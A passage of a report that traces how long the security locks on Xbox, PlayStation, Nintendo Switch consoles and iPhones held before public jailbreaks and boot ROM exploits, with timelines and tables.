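Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, so the designers did not try to stop someone with the thousands of dollars' worth of equipment that chip makers use to analyse their own products. Chen told his audience about a group that had bought several Xboxes and stripped the chip layer by layer to work out where to drill. 3mdeb says that this broke the security features, but does not say which model the group attacked or what it gained. The claim is hard to reconcile with Chen's statement in his abstract that nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy or cheating. Perhaps the group learned how the chip worked without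 finding anything that owners could use.

### Permission to run homebrew, and a partial break

Hobbyists had less reason to attack the Xbox One than other consoles, because in 2016 Microsoft began letting anyone turn a shop-bought console into a development machine and run their own apps on it. One commenter in the forum discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* argues that Microsoft has in effect always supported homebrew, but owners did not have this option for the console's first two and a half years. Another commenter doubts that the console has any real exclusive games. If so, pirates may also have had little to gain from attacking it.

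This developer mode resembles OtherOS on the PlayStation 3, and the Xbox One's long resistance to hacking fits Steil's theory that letting hobbyists run their own code keeps hackers away. But the Xbox One was also unusually well protected, and either could explain its record. Sony offered hobbyists no such mode on the PlayStation 4 and lost control of the kernel early, but comparing the two consoles doesn't show which explanation is right, because they also differed in design.

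The one notable partial break before 2026 came in July 2024, when a hacker known as carrot_c4k3 released Collateral Damage, a kernel exploit for the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series X and S. These consoles run apps and games in separate virtual machines, simulated computers that the hypervisor keeps apart, each with its own kernel. Collateral Damage controlled the kernel for apps but not the hypervisor or the kernel for games, so owners couldn't use it to play copied games. This report counts the kernel as broken from that date, but the exploit gave owners much less than a PlayStation 4 kernel exploit did. Microsoft had also stopped making the Xbox One in 2020.

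### Bliss

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, at the RE//verse conference. The attack briefly lowers the processor's supply voltage, a form of fault injection, and does not rely on a programming mistake.

Microsoft had prepared for glitching. According to TechSpot, the design prevented the reset attack that had worked on the Xbox 360. The boot ROM also paused for random lengths of time, which made a glitch hard to time, and Microsoft had disabled the connections that engineers normally use to observe a running chip. Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments and infer what the boot ROM was doing from its power use and other faint signals.

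Bliss needs two successful glitches during the same start-up. One stops the security processor from switching on its memory protection, and the other makes it run data that the attacker has supplied. Semiconductor Engineering gives each glitch a success rate of about 1%. If the two are independent, the chance that both work is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. An attacker would need 10,000 starts on average, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of success. If each start took one second, which is only an illustration, that would be nearly three hours on average and more than eight for the 95% chance. GliGli's glitch on the Xbox 360 worked about once in four attempts. Finding the right timing for Bliss took far more work, with campaigns of between 100,000 and several million restarts.

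A successful attack gives complete control of the console. The glitches take effect before the boot ROM has derived its keys or checked any signature, so the attacker can get keys that become unavailable after use and decrypt every stage of the firmware. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) says Bliss can also load unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt games. Microsoft can't repair affected consoles with an update.

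But Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) reports that the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X are unaffected. A commenter in the same forum discussion attributes this to extra protection against glitches in later chips, citing Gaasedelen's remarks at the end of his talk.

It is debatable whether Bliss should count as a break of the boot ROM, since demonstrations on stage normally don't. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the attack impractical for widespread use, and TechSpot mentions a modchip only as speculation. But Pure Xbox (2026) describes an hour-long presentation in great technical detail, and TechSpot calls the attack reproducible. The table counts it because a sufficiently skilled owner of a 2013 console could probably repeat it. There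 is no modchip price to compare with Microsoft's $600 target.

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 (Windows Report, *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, 2026), so its boot ROM had lasted about 12 years and 4 months when Gaasedelen spoke in early 2026. Some reports say 13 years, including crtasm's *Xbox One Security Breached by 'Bliss' Voltage Glitching Hack After 13 Years*, probably because they subtracted 2013 from 2026 without counting the months. Microsoft had little left to lose by then, since it had replaced the 2013 model in 2016 and had not made any Xbox One for five years.

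### The Xbox Series X and S

Microsoft's current consoles have held up best among those that have been on sale for several years. Collateral Damage is the only public method known to have given owners control of one, and no public method has reached the boot ROM. According to TechSpot, their security is an updated version of the Xbox One's.

This record may partly reflect a lack of attackers. The forum commenter who discussed the later chips said nobody had yet investigated the current Xbox, though he assumed it would be even harder to break. Gaasedelen needed enormous patience to open a console that was already obsolete. If few people with his skills have tried the newer one, its surviving six years is weaker evidence of a strong lock than surviving six years of constant attack would be. These consoles also have a developer mode, which may give owners less reason to attack the lock.

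### PlayStation 4 and 5: old versions fall, new ones mostly don't

Sony's consoles have a much longer list of breaks. Hackers got an early advantage on the PlayStation 4 because they could read the kernel. The group fail0verflow copied version 1.01 by intercepting data on a connection between parts of the console, and could then search the code for flaws. Chen's team had assumed an attacker would use this sort of tap.

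The table below continues the PlayStation 4 list from version 5.07 and adds the PlayStation 5. It lists the main steps and omits some releases.

| Console | Newest version affected | What the exploit controlled | Public | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | 7.02 | Kernel | July 2020 | 6 years 7 months |
| PlayStation 4 | 9.00 | Kernel | December 2021 | 8 years |
| PlayStation 4 | 11.00 | Kernel | May 2024 | 10 years 5 months |
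| PlayStation 4 | 12.02 | Kernel | 2025 | Over 11 years |
| PlayStation 5 | 4.03 | Kernel, partly | October 2022 | 1 year 10 months |
| PlayStation 5 | 2.70 | Hypervisor | October 2024 | 3 years 11 months |
| PlayStation 5 | 13.60 | Kernel | September 2026 | 5 years 10 months |
| PlayStation 5 | 13.60 | Hypervisor | October 2026 | 5 years 11 months |

The slides from Meffre's Black Hat talk confirm that the exploit for 7.02 used the flaw Andy Nguyen had reported to Sony. The entry for 12.02 is an exploit called Lapse. According to *PSFree version 1.5.1*, it covers every PlayStation 4 version from 1.01 onwards, so an owner who had ignored updates since 2013 could still use it.

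Sony's repairs sometimes show hackers where to look. *PS4 9.00 Kernel Exploit* says that the flaw was found by comparing the kernels in versions 9.00 and 9.03, since Sony's changes were likely to include a fix. An exploit found this way can't work on the newest version, because the flaw is found only after a newer version has fixed it. This helps explain how hackers could repeatedly break into the PlayStation 4's kernel without stopping the current-product clock.

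Sony pays bounties for reported flaws, which also affects when researchers publish them. A researcher who wants the money usually waits for the repair before publishing, as Nguyen did. But this arrangement can fail when a researcher is refused payment. In September 2026, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) reported that a hacker called Jordy had found two PlayStation 5 kernel flaws and submitted them through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. HackerOne told him that he would get nothing because others had already reported them. He then announced that an exploit would soon be public.

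According to ironPeak, the 2024 exploit, PPPwn, reached the kernel over the network through a flaw in old code for handling internet connections. It did not need the usual first step of attacking the web browser, so securing the browser would not have protected the kernel.

The PlayStation 5's first public kernel exploit used a flaw that Sony had already fixed in the PlayStation 4. MP1st reproduces a bounty report whose author says he had reported the same vulnerability for the PlayStation 4 two years earlier. The report cites a security notice for FreeBSD, the free operating system on which Sony based both kernels, and the notice describes the flaw behind the exploit for PlayStation 4 firmware 7.02. Hackers had a rough PlayStation 5 exploit by 29 September 2022 and released a fuller version four days later.

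That exploit gave owners less than a similar one on the PlayStation 4 would have. *Released! PS5 Kernel exploit + Webkit vulnerability for Firmware 4.03* (2022) quotes the exploit's developers, who could read and change the kernel's data and open a hidden settings menu but could not run their own code in the kernel. The processor could execute the kernel's code without letting anyone read it, and the hypervisor stopped anyone from altering it, so the developers could not offer homebrew "for the time being". The PlayStation 3's hypervisor did not protect its kernel this way.

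The PS5's hypervisor held well on newer firmware until October 2026. A May 2025 copy of PSDevWiki's *Exploit Chains* lists hypervisor exploits only for version 2.70 and below, one of them unreleased. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) describes Byepervisor Reborn, which exploits a flaw in how the console wakes from rest mode to gain full access to the hypervisor's memory. It works on version 13.60 and below, and Sony fixed the flaw in 14.10.

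Owners could already run homebrew without it. A kernel exploit called Relapse had appeared in late September for firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60, and it also worked on the PlayStation 5 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* says that it supports a homebrew enabler and also allows pirated games. The highest version it supports is the same as Jordy's, but this doesn't prove that it uses the flaws he found. Sony had released newer firmware about a week earlier. According to the article, any console not updated since then was compatible, but some downloads already required version 14.00.

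An exploit for newer software may also exist. On 19 October 2026 the developer Gezine posted a video that appeared to show kernel access on 14.10, Sony's latest version. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) notes that he had not shared the method and might report it for a bounty first. The article says that pirating games on 14.10 would also need a new hypervisor exploit, although it says Relapse allowed piracy on older versions. Because the video doesn't make the method public, it doesn't end the count of how long the current product has held.

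### The PlayStation 5 keys

On 31 December 2025, reports spread that someone had leaked the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. Harper's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* said the console had "essentially been cracked", but Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* called the leak alleged and said its consequences depended on whether the keys were valid. Both articles relied on the same website, The CyberSec Guru. Neither cites a test of the keys, and Sony had made no statement.

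The leak is plausible but unconfirmed. According to PSDevWiki, fail0verflow announced in November 2021 that it had extracted the console's symmetric root keys, so outsiders may have held keys of this kind for four years. The group said it had obtained them through software, so the first unauthorised code probably ran within a year of launch.

If the leaked keys are genuine, hackers can use them to decrypt the loader and study it for mistakes, and Sony can't change the keys in consoles it has already sold. To make the console accept an altered loader, a hacker would also need either Sony's private signing key or a flaw in the signature check. Nobody has reported a mistake like the one that exposed the PlayStation 3's private key. Harper's claim that the leak lets hackers go on to control what software runs leaves out the hardest step, which is getting that key or finding such a flaw.

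Harper also expected custom firmware and unlicensed game copies soon, and permanently jailbroken consoles in the longer term. Copied games did become easier to run in 2026, but Relapse exploited flaws in the browser and the kernel, and Byepervisor Reborn exploited the flaw in how the console wakes from rest mode. Sony closed both routes with updates, which shows that Tom's Hardware was too pessimistic when it suggested that Sony would be unable to stop future kernel exploits on existing consoles. Decrypted code may have helped someone find these flaws, though the reports on them don't credit the leak. The boot ROM lock still counts as holding, because nobody has shown that they can change what the console starts.

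### The Switch: several groups, one flaw

The Nintendo Switch had the shortest-lived lock of this period. It launched on 3 March 2017 without an ordinary web browser, but with a hidden one for the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. By 14 March two hackers had published their work on running code through an unpatched flaw in that browser, according to The Verge's *Nintendo Switch’s secret browser has a flaw*. TweakTown later reported the hacker Derrekr6's claim that hackers had reached the kernel, and in February 2018 fail0verflow showed the console running Linux. Neither announcement gave owners a method they could use.

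Temkin and fail0verflow both published exploits for a boot ROM flaw in the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia Tegra X1 processor in April 2018, between 13 and 14 months after the console went on sale. The two exploits came out in the same week, according to Warren's *Nintendo’s Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games*.

fail0verflow called the flaw "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it by now". The group had been wary of publishing because it feared that people would use an exploit mainly for piracy, but it expected other homebrew teams to publish anyway and thought that a team selling piracy modchips might get there first. Once several groups know of the same flaw, restraint by one of them achieves little. CTurt could keep his PlayStation 4 code to himself for months, but nobody was in a position to do that for the Switch.

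The mistake also came from Nintendo's supplier, Nvidia. Other devices used the same chip, and fail0verflow thought the exploit could work on any of them.

### The Switch 2: a jailbreak without the kernel

Nintendo launched the Switch 2 on 5 June 2025, and David Buchanan ran his own code on it a day later. He used a userland exploit he had found to draw a checkerboard on the screen. Morales reports in *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* that Buchanan said the exploit had no practical use and admitted he couldn't prove he wasn't just playing a video. Other developers confirmed that the exploit was real.

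In July 2026 Gezine, the PlayStation hacker, announced another userland exploit, which worked offline on every software version of the Switch and Switch 2. The earlier method required owners to transfer saved games through Nintendo's online service, which forced them to install the latest software first. That would have made it useless to anyone keeping an old version in the hope of a kernel exploit. Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* reports, however, that Gezine's exploit stayed inside a single app's sandbox, which isolates the app from the rest of the system, and did not allow piracy.

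The first real jailbreak of the Switch 2 came in October 2026, 16 months after the console's launch. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes about two weeks of work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He connected Codex to a Switch and a Switch 2 so that it could send controller inputs and see the screen. A motorised light-switch presser restarted the Switch 2 when it crashed.

Codex first attacked the hidden browser and disrupted the order in which it ran its code. It then got stuck because the processor wouldn't let it read the browser's code and attached cryptographic signatures to the addresses that an attacker would want to change. Hajhamid looked for an easier way in through games made for the original Switch, which the Switch 2 can also run. Their developers had built them for a processor that lacked the signature feature, and he could read their code because hackers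 had already broken the older console's root of trust. Weaknesses in the old console's software therefore helped him attack the new one.

Hajhamid chose SmileBASIC 4, an app for writing simple programs, because hackers had used an earlier version to get into Nintendo's 3DS. Codex found a mistake in how the app handled lists of values. That mistake gave him control of the app, and a second flaw let him take over the console's file system service.

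Codex's contribution is hard to separate from Hajhamid's. Codex found the flaw in SmileBASIC and produced a modified version of *Mario Kart World* in a day. But Hajhamid picked the app, and he began studying the file service himself while most of his Codex agents were investigating sound and local networking. He says Codex did not succeed at the task he originally gave it, which was to get code running in an ordinary program. It isn't possible to tell from one project how long he would have needed without Codex.

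Hajhamid's jailbreak ran code in the console's system services but did not reach the kernel. Nintendo's kernel leaves much of its work to these separate services, which have more rights than a game but fewer than the kernel. VICE's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Surfaces Online and Allows Mario Kart World Mods* points out that running code in them does not give full kernel control, and that owners have to repeat the process after every restart. No public method is known to have given kernel control by December 2026.

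Even so, owners could run homebrew, alter games and copy their saved files on what was then the newest software. This is a weakness of the kernel clock, which counts the Switch 2 as unbroken even though a jailbreak let owners do many of the things people attack a kernel to do. If control of system services were enough to stop the current-product clock, it would have stopped after 1 year and 4 months.

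SmileBASIC 4 had disappeared from Nintendo's online shop by 23 October, a day after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak on social media, according to Doolan (2026) in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*. On 10 November, version 23.5.0 closed the route from games to system services. The modder OatmealDome said that homebrew could then do only what the game it ran inside could do. *Civilization VII* still offered a way in, and Nintendo can't withdraw cartridges already sold, so repairing the system mattered more than removing one app. Bailey reports in *Nintendo reinstates SmileBasic 4 to the eShop* that the app later returned with its own flaw repaired.

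The update had no effect on consoles whose owners refused to install it, and GamesRadar+'s *As Zelda* found several people online who planned to refuse. In late November the hacker Olmectron released a tool that turns a copied Switch 2 game into a program that a jailbroken console can run. Bailey's *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* describes the tool as experimental, with limited compatibility and some risk of ruining the console. Anthropic's AI model Claude contributed heavily to the code. The tool contains no games or keys, but Bailey saw nothing to stop owners from using it with games they had downloaded without paying.

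In November, someone also claimed to have hacked version 23.5.0 itself. Gezine pointed out that the evidence came from software on a game cartridge, not the console's new system software. NewsBreak corrected its story, *Switch 2 Firmware 23.5.0 Has Apparently Been Hacked*, to call the claim a false alarm.

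## How long have iPhone locks held?

The first iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and hackers jailbroke it 11 days later. The first public jailbreak for iOS 26 came 326 days after Apple released it in September 2025, and it worked only on iPhones with a chip from 2019. No public jailbreak is known for the iPhone 16, on sale since September 2024, or for any iPhone with a later chip.

Apple releases a major version of iOS every autumn and offers it on several years' worth of older phones, so the same phone gets a new lock each year. Unlike the times for consoles, the times in this section therefore run from the release of each version, except those for the boot ROM, which iOS updates can't change.

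### From eleven days to almost three years

The "newest iPhone" in the table is the best-protected model that Apple launched with that version or within two months of it. "At most" marks cases where a tool may have covered some phones before the date used here.

| Version and release | Days to first jailbreak of any iPhone | Days to first jailbreak of the newest iPhone | Tools and phones |
|---|---|---|---|
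| 1, June 2007 | 11 | 11 | The only model |
| 2, July 2008 | 20 at most | 20 at most | PwnageTool, including the iPhone 3G |
| 3, June 2009 | Under 30 | Under 30 | redsn0w; purplera1n for the 3GS |
| 4, June 2010 | About 40 at most | About 40 | JailbreakMe 2.0 for the iPhone 4 |
| 5, October 2011 | 80 at most | About 100 | redsn0w for older phones; Absinthe for the 4S |
| 6, September 2012 | 43 at most | 138 | redsn0w up to the iPhone 4; evasi0n for the 5 |
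| 7, September 2013 | 95 | 95 | evasi0n7, including the 5S |
| 8, September 2014 | 35 | 35 | Pangu8, including the 6 |
| 9, September 2015 | 28 | 28 | Pangu9, including the 6S |
| 10, September 2016 | 100 | 100 | Yalu for the 6S and 7 |
| 11, September 2017 | 97 | 97 | LiberiOS, including the X |
| 12, September 2018 | 225 at most | 225 | Chimera, including the XS |
| 13, September 2019 | 52 | 256 at most | checkra1n up to the X; unc0ver for the 11 |
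| 14, September 2020 | 197 at most | 197 at most | Taurine, including the 12 |
| 15, September 2021 | 362 | 443 | palera1n up to the X; XinaA15 for the 13 |
| 16, September 2022 | 685 at most | 685 at most | Dopamine 2, including the 14 |
| 17, September 2023 | 1,054 | 1,054 | Dopamine 3.0, including the 15 |
| 18, September 2024 | 690 | None known | Dopamine 3.0, XS to 11 |
| 26, September 2025 | 326 | None known | Dopamine 3.0, the 11 and second SE |
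| 27, September 2026 | None known | None known | |

The figure for iOS 16 comes from a July 2024 report, iClarified's *Dopamine 2.2 Jailbreak Released* (2024), which describes an update to an existing tool, so the true wait was shorter. Palera1n also jailbroke the iPhone 8 and X on iOS 16. For iOS 17, some partial tools let owners of version 17.0 install unsigned apps from 2024 onwards, but a full jailbreak took almost three years.

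The delay has not grown steadily. Owners waited less time for a jailbreak of iOS 8 or 9 than of iOS 6, because two Chinese teams, Pangu and TaiG, had taken up jailbreaking by then and worked quickly. The waits for iOS 17, 18 and 26 get shorter because a single release on 7 August 2026 opened all three, and the later versions had been out for less time, so they don't show that Apple's locks were getting weaker.

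Jailbreaks have also become less useful. Up to Pangu9 in 2015, the main tools usually offered an "untethered" jailbreak, which survived a restart. Most jailbreaks since 2016 stop working when the phone restarts, and the owner has to run an app or connect a computer to restore them. Since iOS 15, Apple has sealed the system files with a signature, so current jailbreaks leave those files unchanged and keep their own in a separate folder.

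The newest software has become harder to jailbreak as well. In 2010 and 2011 an owner could jailbreak an iPhone by visiting a web page. As late as spring 2020, unc0ver used a flaw that Apple did not fix until iOS 13.5.1 on 1 June. That was probably the last time someone could buy the newest iPhone, install the newest software and jailbreak it. XinaA15, which jailbroke the iPhone 13 in December 2022, worked only up to iOS 15.4.1, although iOS 16 had been out for almost three months.

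### Dopamine 3.0

Lars Fröder, a German security researcher known as opa334, released the jailbreak Dopamine 3.0 in August 2026. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* reports that iOS 26 had gone 326 days without a jailbreak. On iOS 26, it says, Dopamine supports only versions 26.0 and 26.0.1 on devices with Apple's A12 or A13 chip. The A12 phones, the XS and XR, can't install iOS 26. That leaves the iPhone 11 family, the second-generation iPhone SE and some iPads, according to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026).

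Few owners of those phones would still have had a version of iOS that Dopamine 3.0 could jailbreak. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) dates version 26.6 to 27 July, eleven days before Dopamine 3.0 came out. Owners who had kept up with updates couldn't use the jailbreak, and they generally couldn't reinstall older versions, because Apple stops signing them. Dopamine 3.0 therefore doesn't end the count of how long the lock on current products has held.

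Dopamine 3.0 does less for newer phones. iClarified lists iOS 17.3.1, from early 2024, as the newest version that anyone can jailbreak on an iPhone with an A14 to A17 Pro chip. An iPhone 11 from 2019 can therefore run a jailbreak on much more recent software than an iPhone 15 from 2023.

### checkm8 and usbliter8

The timing of boot ROM breaks differs from that of everything in the table, because a hacker can find one at any point in a chip's life. George Hotz's limera1n broke the iPhone 4's boot ROM in October 2010. iDownloadBlog's *iPadOS 26 drops support for iPad (7th generation)* says its author can remember only one major boot ROM exploit for Apple devices before checkm8, which was published in September 2019. On 18 June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published another, usbliter8, which Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) calls an unexpected release.

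checkm8 relies on a programming mistake called a use-after-free. When someone interrupts a USB transfer in the phone's recovery mode, the boot ROM releases a block of memory but keeps its address. A later transfer then writes to that address, although the memory may by now hold something else. Apple had carried the mistake from chip to chip for years, so one discovery opened every iPhone from the 4S to the X.

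usbliter8 begins with a fault in the hardware. As MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* explains, the chip's USB controller keeps a pointer to the place in memory where it will put the next piece of incoming data. The controller moves this pointer forward by the amount of data it stores, but when it starts again it moves the pointer back by a fixed distance. If the pieces are unusually small, the pointer goes back further than it came forward. An attacker can repeat this to make the controller write into memory it should never touch, including memory the boot ROM is using.

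| Chip | First sold | Boot ROM exploit | Age of chip at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | March 2011 | checkm8 | 8 years 6 months |
| A6 | September 2012 | checkm8 | 7 years |
| A7 | September 2013 | checkm8 | 6 years |
| A8 | September 2014 | checkm8 | 5 years |
| A9 | September 2015 | checkm8 | 4 years |
| A10 | September 2016 | checkm8 | 3 years |
| A11 | September 2017 | checkm8 | 2 years |
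| A12 | September 2018 | usbliter8 | Almost 7 years 9 months |
| A13 | September 2019 | usbliter8 | Almost 6 years 9 months |
| A14 | October 2020 | None known | Over 6 years old in December 2026 |

The A11 is not vulnerable to usbliter8 because its USB software, unlike that of the A12 and A13, resets the pointer after every piece of data. The A14 and later chips have another defence, a unit that limits which parts of memory a device such as the USB controller may reach. The A12 and A13 also have this unit, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that their boot ROMs set it up in a way that let the stray writes through, while later boot ROMs appear to set it up correctly.

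The A13 was much harder to exploit than the A12 because its boot ROM checks signatures on some of the addresses stored in memory. Paradigm Shift needed a long series of steps to get around these checks. On either chip, the exploit lets an attacker lower the phone's security settings and start unsigned software. It doesn't directly break into the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that protects the owner's data, but Paradigm Shift warned that it makes the Enclave easier to attack.

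Every iPhone generation from the 4 to the 11 now has a publicly broken boot ROM. The A14's has held for just over six years, less time than the A12's or the A13's did, so it is too early to say that Apple has solved the problem. The ages in the table also come from only two discoveries. The A11's boot ROM was two years old and the A5's was eight and a half when the same flaw was found in both on the same day, so we can infer little from these ages about how much harder one chip was to break than the other.

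Six weeks after checkm8 appeared, hobbyists released checkra1n, a working jailbreak for phones up to the iPhone X, but nobody had turned usbliter8 into a jailbreak by August 2026. iClarified describes usbliter8 as a proof of concept and credits the Dopamine jailbreak's support for the A12 and A13 chips to other flaws. One reason for the lack of a usbliter8 jailbreak may be inconvenience, since the exploit requires a small circuit board attached to the phone. Another may be that the affected phones are old. The newest, the second-generation iPhone SE, had come out more than six years earlier, in April 2020.

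Apple can't fix the flaw that checkm8 exploits, but it has made the exploit less useful by ending support for the affected devices in new system versions. iOS 17 dropped the last vulnerable iPhones, and iPadOS 26 dropped the last vulnerable iPad. Owners can still jailbreak these devices each time they start, but the devices can only run older software. On the iPhone 8 and X, owners must also turn off the passcode to use palera1n, the current tool based on checkm8.

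### What a kernel flaw no longer gives an owner

Kernel control was enough to run homebrew and copied games on the PlayStation 4, and it used to be enough to run unapproved software on an iPhone. Apple has since added protections that limit what an attacker can do with a kernel flaw and, more recently, protections that make the flaw itself hard to exploit.

An early measure stops attackers from rewriting the kernel's code. During start-up, the loader puts the kernel in a region of memory that the hardware then locks against changes. Apple protects the software on the phone's smaller supporting processors in much the same way, using a separate region.

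Attackers who can't change the kernel's code can still misuse it. A running program stores addresses in memory that determine which code runs next, and overwriting one can make the kernel run its own instructions in a harmful order. Apple introduced pointer authentication with the A12 chip in 2018 to prevent this. The processor adds a short cryptographic signature to the address and checks it before use, so an attacker can still alter the address but can't produce a matching signature. A similar feature delayed Codex in the Switch 2's browser.

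Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* acknowledges that the original version of pointer authentication leaked small differences in timing, which an attacker could use to identify a valid signature. Hackers had earlier used a similar leak to reinstall old software on the Xbox 360.

Apple's next layer, the Page Protection Layer (PPL), protects the page tables. An iPhone divides its memory into pages of 16 kilobytes, and the page tables record what each page is for, including whether the processor may run its contents as code. An attacker who controlled the kernel could once bypass Apple's signature checks by editing these tables to mark a page of unsigned software as runnable. PPL let only a small, protected part of the kernel edit the tables. An attacker with only a kernel flaw could then still read and change a great deal of data, but could not run unsigned software.

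Starting with iOS 17, Apple replaced PPL on its newer chips with the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM). SPTM does the same job from outside the kernel and has more privilege than the kernel, much like a small hypervisor. Apple says its guarantees hold even after an attacker has taken over the kernel, which is a protection the PlayStation 3's hypervisor did not offer.

Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the A19 chip in the iPhone 17 in September 2025, acts earlier in an attack. Most kernel exploits begin by making the kernel write past the end of a block of memory or use a block it has already released. On the A19, each block has a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to requests with the same tag. When the kernel reuses a block, it changes the tag. A mismatch immediately shuts down the program that made the request.

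The tags are only four bits long, which gives 16 possible values. A blind guess is therefore right about one time in 16, and an attack that needs three correct guesses works about once in

16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096

attempts, with a crash almost every other time. An attacker would do much better by finding out the tags first, so Apple put a good deal of work into keeping them secret, including changes to how the chip predicts upcoming instructions.

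Apple tested the result by having its own attack team try to rebuild exploits that spyware makers had used against iPhones. The team couldn't get any of them to work, even after swapping in new flaws. Apple has an interest in that finding, but Elcomsoft, which has the opposite interest because it sells software that investigators use to copy data from phones, reached a similar one. *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* (Afonin, 2026) describes running the company's exploit on many devices with the same version of iOS. It worked on most of them, but the iPhone 17 and iPads with the M5 chip, which has the same protection, closed the app as soon as the exploit began.

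Someone got past this layer too in less than a year. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) describes how a three-person team with AI assistance bypassed it on the M5 in five days, using two flaws. The bypass has not led to an iPhone 17 jailbreak. Such a bypass lets an attacker exploit the kernel flaw that the tags were supposed to block, but an owner who wants to run unsigned software still has to get past SPTM.

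SPTM is therefore the layer that matters most for owners, and as of August 2026 nobody had published a bypass for it on iOS 17.4 or later. In *Dopamine 3.0*, opa334 says that a bypass called Titan opened newer chips up to iOS 17.3.1, and that support stops there because no SPTM bypass exists. The A12 and A13 still use PPL, which another bypass, momentarius, defeats up to iOS 18.7.1 and 26.0.1.

As far as is publicly known, this had not changed by December 2026. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September and version 27.2 in late October, and no jailbreak for either had appeared. opa334 had already prepared Dopamine for the test versions of iOS 27, but only on simulated iPhones run by the company Corellium. Jailbreaking a real phone would require an SPTM bypass and a new kernel flaw, because Apple had fixed the ones Dopamine uses.

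### Who still finds the flaws?

For the first few years, hobbyists found most of the flaws. Hotz was a teenager when he began, and the iPhone Dev Team, a loose group with no connection to Apple, gave its tools away. By iOS 10, jailbreak makers relied more on professionals. Luca Todesco's Yalu used flaws that Google researchers had published, and Ian Beer of Google appears in the credits of LiberiOS, Electra and unc0ver. Researchers like Beer normally publish after the manufacturer has fixed a flaw, which helps explain why later jailbreaks often worked only on outdated versions of iOS.

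Dopamine 3.0's kernel exploit came from malware called DarkSword. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how it combines six flaws to take over an iPhone when its owner visits a web page. From November 2025, Google's analysts saw several surveillance companies and suspected government hackers use it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The attackers stole messages, passwords, location histories and, in some cases, data from cryptocurrency wallets.

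Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025 and published its account on 18 March 2026. In May, opa334's *Dopamine 2.5 Beta 3* announced support for iOS 17.0 to 18.7.1 on older chips and listed several problems with DarkSword on particular devices. The August release added ClearSword, a tidier and apparently more reliable version of the same exploit. Dopamine's support on the A12 and A13 stops at iOS 18.7.1 and 26.0.1 because Apple fixed the two kernel flaws that DarkSword uses in versions 18.7.2 and 26.1.

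In 2011, when JailbreakMe jailbroke iPhones from a web page, Germany's information security agency warned that criminals could use the same weakness. In 2026 the exploit passed from spies to hobbyists instead. Updates against spyware can also block existing jailbreaks. In March 2026 Apple updated iOS 15, by then more than four years old, to protect phones from another spyware kit called Coruna. The update temporarily stopped the Dopamine jailbreak from working on phones that can't run a newer version of iOS.

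Spies can also do more with a kernel flaw than owners can. Google's analysts point out that DarkSword's makers wrote the whole attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages. It ran inside programs that Apple had already approved, so it needed no bypass for PPL or SPTM. That approach works for stealing messages, but not for an owner who wants to install unapproved software, which requires running unsigned programs. In *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025*, opa334 (2025) calls signature checking the main thing a jailbreak has to defeat.

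Elcomsoft's customers benefit from the same difference. In April 2026, 100 days before the first iOS 26 jailbreak, the company could copy the files from most devices running iOS 26.0 or 26.0.1, including phones that Dopamine still can't jailbreak on those versions. An investigator with Elcomsoft's software could read such a phone's protected files while its owner couldn't install homebrew on it. The kernel clock is therefore less informative for iPhones than for older consoles, because kernel control no longer amounts to a jailbreak.

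Many of the people with the necessary skills now work in this industry. opa334's slides list his employer as Cellebrite Labs, part of a company that sells phone-extraction tools to police. The credits of checkra1n also list Cellebrite. Apple has hired at least two well-known jailbreakers. The developers who still make public tools build them partly from what professionals have disclosed, leaked or lost control of.

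### Hardening, high prices or fading interest?

iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*, published before iOS 26 came out, was written by someone who had used jailbroken iPhones for 15 years. He argued that Apple's protections had made jailbreaks too laborious, its rewards had led people to report the flaws that jailbreaks depend on, and its software had improved until most people no longer wanted a jailbreak. Jailbreaking had not ended, since Dopamine 3.0 came out about a year later, but he was right that phones with recent chips and recent software would stay locked.

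DarkSword makes it possible to partly separate hardening from the other causes, because it gave hobbyists the same kernel flaws to use on many chips at once. Within five months of Google's report, they had a jailbreak for iOS 18 and 26.0 on the A12 and A13, which rely on PPL, but by December they still had none on newer chips. High prices and a shortage of volunteers would have affected both groups of phones. If anything, the newer ones should have attracted more effort, because more people use them. SPTM is the most likely explanation for the difference, although someone may be keeping a bypass private. Afonin's test provides similar evidence for Memory Integrity Enforcement, since only the chip differed, not the software or the exploit.

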